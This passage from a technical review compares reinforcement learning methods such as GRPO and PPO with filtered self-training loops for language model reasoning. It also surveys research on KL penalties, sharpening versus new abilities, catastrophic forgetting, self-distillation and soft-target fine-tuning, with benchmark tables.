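The KL penalty changes what training converges to. With a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, the rule that He and colleagues derived for majority votes. In the A and B example, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the success rate from 20% to 65%, where it would stay, much as the reset loop with a halfway fit stopped at 60%. The best policy would also keep A and B at 3 to 1, just as it preserves the ratio of exploits to sound solutions. With $\beta = 0.05$, the limit on the success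 rate is above 99.9%, but the penalty still discourages changes that earn no reward.

Results differ on whether the penalty is necessary. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a coefficient of 0.05 was critical to stop PPO from collapsing after more than a hundred updates. Huang and colleagues got higher accuracy and shorter outputs without a penalty. Samineni and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points in three tests and raised it by 4.7 points in a fourth. These studies used different models and algorithms, so a weak penalty may matter mainly when training is otherwise unstable.

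The penalty is also narrower than a reset, because it compares the model's outputs with the original's only on the training prompts. A reset restores every weight, including those that matter mainly for other tasks. The two methods may therefore differ more in how much the model forgets than in how well it learns the trained task.

### An 11-point advantage for GRPO

Chaudhry's experiment is a useful test because GRPO and RFT were given the same problems and the same automatic check. In each problem, the model must take a range of integers, remove some, sometimes transform the rest, and compute a result such as their sum or median. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and in the main comparison they trained on 73 problems that this model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

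For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model and fine-tuned on all the correct ones. A second version sampled 64 solutions per problem in each of three rounds, using the latest model after round one. GRPO ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty, sampling eight solutions to each of eight problems per step. The table gives each method's average over three training runs, while the base model was evaluated once. The last column covers 100 of the 300 test problems.

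| Model | One answer, most probable tokens | One answer, sampled | At least one of 64 samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than single-round RFT (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.1). GRPO sampled 19,200 solutions and RFT sampled 14,016, but the difference in sample count does not explain the gap. With equal numbers of samples, GRPO also led by 8.4 points after training on 100 easy problems and by 9.2 points after training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty.

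Most of GRPO's gain over the base model came from hard problems. They accounted for 85% of the gain after training on the mixed set, 76% after training on the 73 selected problems, and 56% after training on easy problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, and the three single-round RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO scored 58.0% on the same test problems after training on the mixed set, 52.7% after training on the 73 selected problems, and 40.7% after training on easy problems.

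Chaudhry predicted before training that much of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring problems that the model always or never solves. If so, training RFT only on problems the model sometimes solves should have closed most of the gap. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower than it did on the full mixed set, while GRPO scored about the same on both sets. On the mixed set, the share of groups whose eight solutions all got the same verdict rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% near the end, so GRPO itself was filtering out more of the problems as training went on.

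Three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 points, or about 30% of the gap. This result is suggestive at best, because testing the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also trained for more steps and on more correct solutions, so fresher samples may not account for the whole improvement. Each round continued from the previous one, so the experiment did not test resetting to the base model.

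Better formatting may explain much of RFT's improvement on sampled answers. In a control run, GRPO rewarded any completed answer in the right format, even if it was wrong. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%, higher than with any version of RFT. Accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token fell to 63.7%, so rewarding format alone cannot explain ordinary GRPO's gain on that measure.

GRPO also produced longer solutions than RFT and hit the length limit more often. Chaudhry counted unfinished solutions as wrong, but GRPO would still be 7.8 points ahead in the main comparison if all of RFT's unfinished solutions counted as right and all of GRPO's as wrong. The GRPO training loss did not divide by each output's length in the way that Samineni and colleagues criticise, so that division cannot be the only cause of longer outputs.

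The main weakness of the comparison is the RFT baseline. Chaudhry kept every correct solution, so easy problems dominated the data. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training solutions (7.5%). Capping the number of solutions per problem could have helped where GRPO gained most. The experiment also used only one synthetic task and one four-billion-parameter model, with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. It shows that GRPO beat this form of RFT in a small-data setting, but a stronger filtered loop might have done better.

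### Why other experiments find a smaller gap

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++ reached 52.5% and GRPO 53.9%, compared with 23.6% for the base model. On Llama 3.2 3B, they reached 27.5% and 29.4%, compared with 14.0%. RAFT++ scored close to GRPO while training only on correct outputs, so learning directly from failures added little in these experiments.

Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO reduces to a filtered, iterative form of SFT. Their derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that clipping never takes effect. Every token of an output then has the same advantage, so the update raises the log-probability of right outputs and lowers that of wrong ones. This describes the form of the update correctly, but GRPO is still not equivalent to a loop that collects a fixed data set and retrains the base model on it, because their method lowers the probability of wrong outputs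 instead of only discarding them, and samples continually from the latest weights.

Their results also show that the differences depend on the task.

| Model and task | Fresh correct outputs only | Fresh correct and wrong outputs, equal weights | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6% | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
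| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | 56.9% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

The methods scored similarly on GSM8K. On Countdown, training on correct outputs alone was almost 18 points worse than GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but about six points better for the smaller one. Training only on wrong outputs worked well on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown with both Qwen models. Training on wrong outputs can therefore help or hurt, and methods with similar average scores on easy problems can perform differently on other problems.

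GSM8K may also be a poor test for comparing the methods. Some models scored near zero before training, including DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned for mathematics. Such a low score suggests that the model failed to give its answers in the required format. If so, every method could produce a large gain by teaching the format, even if it did little to improve reasoning.

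These studies probably differ most importantly from Chaudhry's in how often they took new samples from the current model. Xiong and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues did so throughout training, whereas Chaudhry's RFT did so once or three times. Xiong and colleagues also used more data, about 860,000 problems, so their model had less opportunity to memorise repeated solutions than Chaudhry's, which was trained for several passes on at most 100 problems. Chaudhry points out both differences and does not claim to contradict the earlier results.

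Tuning does not obviously explain Chaudhry's larger gap. Chaudhry searched 27 combinations of settings and data for RFT, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work on the same kind of task. But the three-round version had no separate search, and its learning rate was one-fifth of GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues gave RAFT the same settings as GRPO, so tuning RAFT separately might have narrowed their already small gap.

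Some claims that reinforcement learning beats SFT are about SFT on text the model did not generate. Huang and colleagues report a large advantage for on-policy training, but their SFT targets came from people or a larger model. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions lowered the smallest model's accuracy on MATH from 22.6% to 8.0%. This result supports using text close to what the model would write, but it does not test fine-tuning on the model's own correct outputs.

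### A reset loop against PPO

Havrilla and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration that restarted from the base model each round. In each round, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 model on the accumulated data. They repeated this until validation accuracy stopped improving. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, instead trained the model continuously on its own recent samples.

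In the first set of results below, both methods began with a model fine-tuned on human solutions. Expert iteration used it to generate its first data set, while PPO continued training from its weights. In the other two sets of results, both methods began with the pretrained model and a prompt containing two worked examples.

| Starting point and test | Expert iteration, 7B | PPO, 7B | Expert iteration, 13B | PPO, 13B |
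|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, GSM8K | 48% | 44% | 53% | 51% |
| No human solutions, GSM8K | 31% | 32% | 40% | 41% |
| No human solutions, SVAMP | 58% | 44% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration beat PPO in four of the six comparisons, by a large margin on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. PPO was one point ahead at both model sizes on GSM8K without human solutions. With human solutions, PPO needed about 60,000 samples to reach its best accuracy, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO needed more memory and so produced samples more slowly. On GSM8K without human solutions, reducing expert iteration to four samples per problem brought its total number of samples close to PPO's and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

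These results are from 2024, with older models, and developers have since improved reinforcement learning considerably. The results show that repeated filtering and retraining could compete with PPO as researchers used it then, but we cannot tell from them how the same loop would compare with a well-tuned GRPO run on a current model.

Havrilla and colleagues agree with Zelikman and colleagues about resetting, and call it crucial for the best performance. The main results from Havrilla and colleagues include PPO and expert iteration with resets, but not expert iteration that continues from the last checkpoint. Chaudhry and Xiong and colleagues compared continuing filtered loops with reinforcement learning, but did not include a reset version. None of these comparisons includes all three methods. A fair test would give a reset loop, a continuing loop and GRPO the same problems and number of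 samples, and cap the solutions per problem in both filtered loops.

### Sharpening or extending what the model can do

As with ReST-EM, higher single-attempt accuracy may only mean that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve given many attempts. Researchers call this sharpening, and use pass@k with a large $k$ to check whether the model can also solve problems it couldn't before.

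Chaudhry found that GRPO sharpened abilities the base model already had. GRPO raised sampled accuracy by more than 30 points in the main comparison, but the base model had already solved 98 of the 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and no trained model solved more. Chaudhry notes that Yue and others (2025) reported the same effect for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, this test could hardly have detected new abilities, because the base model left only two problems unsolved.

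Havrilla and colleagues found that a Llama 2 7B model solved 76% of GSM8K problems at least once in 96 attempts after a short period of SFT, and 80% after PPO. Training for twice as long with SFT instead lowered this figure to 72%, although it raised single-attempt accuracy from 36% to 41%. Reinforcement learning therefore avoided the loss of coverage that further SFT on fixed human solutions caused. Havrilla and colleagues still conclude that it found few solutions beyond the reach of a lightly fine-tuned model.

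The effect of reinforcement learning can depend on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied GRPO to pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. When a checkpoint was first fine-tuned on reference solutions, pass@32 on GSM8K rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. Without this fine-tuning, both measures rose during reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the reference solutions had already taught the model much of what it could otherwise have discovered for itself.

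On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5% to 10% but never matched SFT on reference solutions. At the earliest checkpoints on GSM8K, some runs improved greatly and others barely did, and the reported scores came from the best of four runs.

A higher pass@32 can also mean either that training extended the set of problems the model can solve or that it sharpened the model, making solutions it could already find more likely. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the original model would almost certainly have solved the problem in 1,000 attempts. Much of what looks like extension at 32 attempts could therefore be sharpening.

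With both methods, training on some problems can help the model find new solutions to others. On-policy training can use such a solution at the next update, while a filtered loop can use it only in the next round. This could let reinforcement learning make more progress within the same sampling budget, particularly on hard problems, but comparing pass@k before and after training cannot show whether it did. To find out, researchers would have to record when the model first solved each problem and compare this with the base model's success rate over many more attempts.

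## Effects on abilities outside the trained task

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so an update that makes a mathematical solution more likely can also change how the model follows instructions or answers a medical question. Neither the SFT loss nor the expected reward measures these side effects, because both are computed only on the training prompts.

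A model can score lower on a test without having lost the ability being tested. For example, a model trained to end every answer in one format may fail a test that expects another. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that seemed lost.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Nobody can test everything a model is able to do, so it would help to have a warning sign that developers can measure on the new task alone. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the KL divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

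$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\right]\right].$$

Equally accurate models can be at very different distances from the base model. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the base model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 and is otherwise wrong. Each row shows the result of moving the base model halfway to a different set of correct targets. C is a correct answer that the base model almost never gives.

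| Targets (invented example) | A | B | C | Wrong | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers | 45% | 15% | 0% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Always B | 7.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Always C | 7.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 |

All three models are right 60% of the time. If KL divergence predicts forgetting, the first should lose least on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The SFT targets came from an oracle, which was DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used the same prompts with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Gentler training causes less forgetting but also less learning, so they trained dozens of models with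 each method under different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs.

As accuracy on the new task rose, the earlier scores stayed almost unchanged with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss. SFT showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

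Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for the cause in a much smaller network, which they could train to convergence many times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. When it was shown an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different distributions of answers were equally accurate. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58%.

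In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, and say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

The small network also let Shenfeld and colleagues run a more direct test. They calculated which accurate labels were closest to the pretrained network's own answers and used those labels for SFT. The network forgot less after this SFT than after reinforcement learning. Forgetting in that network therefore depended on which answers it learned, not on whether it learned them through SFT or reinforcement learning.

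### How far each loop can move

In the halfway-fit examples, resetting puts a firm limit on the distance. If a round moves the model a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its targets, every output keeps at least $1-\alpha$ of the probability it had when the round began. After $t$ rounds this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_t\right] \le \log\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ (resetting)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_t\right] \le t\,\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ (continuing)}.$$

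With $\alpha = 0.5$, a reset loop never gets further than 0.69 from the base model, however many rounds it runs. After three rounds, a continuing loop can reach 2.08 if its targets are always C, and reaches 1.36 if its targets are its own correct answers. The continuing loop's limit grows with every round unless developers add a constraint such as a KL penalty. A long round can still move a reset model far from the base model, since the limit is 4.6 at $\alpha = 0.99$.

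On-policy reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it tends to find solutions near the base model because it reweights outputs that the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a result about filtering. Let $p$ be the model's distribution, $p(S)$ its success rate and $p(\cdot\mid S)$ the distribution of its correct outputs. Any distribution $q$ that gives only correct outputs satisfies

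$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q\,\|\,p\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left[q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\right] - \log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. Discarding the wrong outputs therefore gives the closest distribution that is always right. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the forgetting experiments, but in the small network it predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

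From this, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the base model that is always right. Their proof assumes a family of policies that neural networks don't generally form. It also treats training as a repeated cycle of filtering and refitting, with each refit exact or nearly so, which describes repeated filtered SFT better than it describes many small gradient steps. In the earlier example, small steps made A 39 times as common as B at 99% success. The resulting policy is near the closest one with the same success rate, but doesn't reach it. Measured in the proof's direction, its distance from the base model is 1.74, compared with 1.54 for the closest policy and 2.91 for one whose correct answers are all B.

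If this were the whole explanation, a single round of SFT on the model's own correct outputs should forget very little.

### Fresh outputs and stored ones

Shenfeld and colleagues tested one form of this on the chemistry questions, sampling from the current model at every step and training only on the correct outputs. This caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that also penalised wrong outputs, written by another model, gave results similar to ordinary SFT. Using the model's own fresh outputs therefore mattered more than penalising mistakes.

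Chen and colleagues also tested training on stored outputs. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles, and measured the average drop on the other two tasks as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. Ordinary SFT used correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B as targets. "Self-SFT" sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and trained on the correct ones for two epochs.

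GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT on the 70B model's responses. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, SFT improved its MMLU score by 11.1 points but reduced its performance elsewhere by 38.5 points, while GRPO improved its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. The table gives the results for the two smallest models, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets.

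| Model and trained task | Drop after Self-SFT | Drop after SFT on 70B responses | Drop after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
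| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Training on filtered self-generated targets caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's targets in three cases and more in the other three. KL divergence correctly separates GRPO from both kinds of SFT, but it ranks the two kinds of SFT in the wrong order in four of the six cases. It also predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in Llama with no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen with 14 points of forgetting. Over all the runs in this comparison, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may explain some of these mismatches.

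Self-SFT may have caused so much forgetting partly because five samples represent the whole distribution of correct outputs poorly. Suppose a model can word a correct solution in 1,000 equally likely ways. Fitting all of them moves the model only the minimum distance, but fitting five of them exactly moves it a further log 200, or 5.3, measured in the direction the proof uses. Drawing new samples trains the model on many more wordings. The training settings were also aggressive. The learning rate for these small models was 20 times that for the larger ones, and Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the trained task lower, even after more epochs.

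Chen and colleagues avoided most of the forgetting while refreshing the training data less often than GRPO does. In "Iterative-SFT", they generated new targets from the latest model at the start of each epoch. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's responses, with little or no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also ruled out GRPO's KL penalty and its comparison between outputs as explanations for its advantage. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which they ran without that comparison, learned less in most cases but forgot about as little. Both papers reject a proposal by Lai and others (2025) that the advantage comes from how reinforcement learning weights its outputs and not from the outputs being on-policy.

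Chen and colleagues' explanation starts from where the samples come from, which is the targets in SFT and the policy in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses this difference to contrast the two objectives. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the targets were some way from the new curve, SFT stretched that curve towards them and took probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve towards the targets and left the old one mostly intact. However, when the policy had only one curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, and even with two it began to forget when the new task was far enough away.

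### What this implies for a reset loop

The Self-SFT column effectively shows the first round of a base-reset loop, because the model trains once, from its starting weights, on its own filtered outputs. Resetting cannot reduce the forgetting in that round, which was already serious in these small models.

Iterative-SFT is closer to a full loop, but it probably continues from the latest weights. Chen and colleagues never mention a reset, and they treat a round as an epoch, which suggests a single continuous run. They cite as examples both STaR, which resets, and Xiong and colleagues' work, which doesn't. In a reset loop the benefit might be smaller, because from round two onwards the targets would be fresh for the latest model but not for the base model being trained.

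Two other results suggest that a model can learn from a later policy's outputs without much forgetting, at least when that policy has stayed close to the starting point. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the outputs that GRPO had generated during training, the gains were slightly smaller than with GRPO and the forgetting was slightly greater. In the small network, SFT on data from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's accuracy on both the new task and the old one. Both experiments resemble the restarts in EvolveSearch and DeepSeek-R1.

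The evidence over several rounds is less favourable to continuing from the previous round's model. Wu, Li and Liu found that accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell over repeated rounds of iterative SFT, even though every round used new samples. ReST-EM's better transfer to HumanEval also favours resetting. These results don't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues', since the models, tasks and training lengths all differ. A direct test would run Iterative-SFT with and without resets on the same prompts, for at least as many rounds as Wu and colleagues used, and measure performance on the unrelated tasks after each round.

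### Scoring the model's own outputs token by token

A filter keeps or discards each output as a whole. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an output, and training moves its next-token probabilities at every point towards those of a teacher model. As in DAgger, this trains the student to continue after its own mistakes.

The teacher normally has to be a stronger model. In self-distillation, it is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher a demonstration $c$ of how to answer the prompt $x$. Their method, SDFT, aims to minimise

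$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x, c)\right],$$

where the student $\pi_\theta$ sees only the prompt. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave probability 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.5 as well, the token adds nothing to the loss on that sample. If the teacher gives it 0.01, it adds log 50, or 3.9, so the correction falls mostly where the demonstration would have changed the model's mind. The paper derives the method from this loss but reports that the divergence in the other direction worked best in practice.

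SDFT resembles STaR's use of hints, except that the model without the hint writes the text and the model with the hint scores it. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without demonstrations and 100% when shown a demonstration for each problem. The KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 for the model with demonstrations in its prompt and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When one model learned three tasks in sequence without resetting, SDFT preserved its earlier skills, while SFT made it worse at each task once training moved on to the next.

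By default, SDFT's teacher uses a running average of the student's weights, so the teacher changes during training. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with this kind of teacher can fail. The paper studied SDPO, a related method that gives the teacher feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). Models trained with SDPO on a succession of tasks forgot more than those trained with GRPO, and sometimes collapsed. Their weights and responses drifted further, and the teacher and student reinforced each other's errors.

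This resembles the feedback in majority-vote training, where fixing the labels in advance made training more stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data alone are not enough, and that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and its token-level feedback is reliable. Their results limit the claim for self-distillation but do not overturn the SDFT experiments, because SDPO's teacher has different information from SDFT's. The results are also further evidence that training on fresh outputs does not guarantee small drift.

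### Soft targets that keep the base model's probabilities

It is also possible to limit drift with stored text from an oracle by changing what the loss asks for. Ordinary SFT asks the model to give each target token a probability of 1 and every alternative 0, even where several words would do equally well. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, ask only that the target token reach a minimum probability, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the base model. If the base model gives target token $y^\star$ probability $\pi_0(y^\star)$ and the minimum is $\tau_x$, the new target distribution is

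$$q(y^\star) = \max\{\pi_0(y^\star), \tau_x\}, \qquad q(v) = \pi_0(v)\,\frac{1-q(y^\star)}{1-\pi_0(y^\star)} \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

Suppose the base model gives the target token a probability of 0.1 and two alternatives 0.6 and 0.3. With a minimum of 0.7 for the target token, the new target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first alternative remains twice as likely as the second. If the base model already gives the target token more than 0.7, training uses the base model's distribution unchanged. Jing and colleagues set the minimum separately for each training example, so that the targets close a chosen share of the gap between the base model and ordinary SFT.

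Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, show how SoFT differs from giving surprising tokens less weight in the loss. Reducing a token's weight is equivalent to filling the rest of the target distribution with the current model's probabilities, which add no gradient. SoFT fills it with the base model's probabilities instead, so training pulls a model that has drifted back toward the base model.

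Jing and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 36,000 reasoning examples from several stronger models, and Qwen3-8B on 8,252 examples of agent tasks. The table shows some of the results. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

| Model and test | Base model | SFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenR1-Math | 52.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 92.1% | 82.4% | 97.4% |
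| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (MBPP+) | 68.8% | 59.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool calls (BFCL V4) | 40.2% | 21.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, customer service in new domains | 20.7% | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, terminal tasks (TMax) | 7.3% | 16.0% | 9.3% |

SoFT improved 22 of 24 scores over the base models and drifted about a tenth as far from them as SFT did. Staying this close had a drawback on the terminal tasks, where SFT learned much more. The tests outside the training data cover the same broad areas as the training examples, so they are an easier check on forgetting than the unrelated benchmarks in *RL's Razor*. The main comparison includes only methods that train on fixed demonstrations, so it doesn't show how SoFT would compare with GRPO or with training on fresh outputs.

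SoFT should combine easily with a base-reset loop, because every round starts from the same model that supplies SoFT's probabilities. It could be most useful with oracle-standardised targets, whose wording may have low probability under the base model. Jing and colleagues trained each model only once, so they did not test whether the benefit lasts over repeated rounds.
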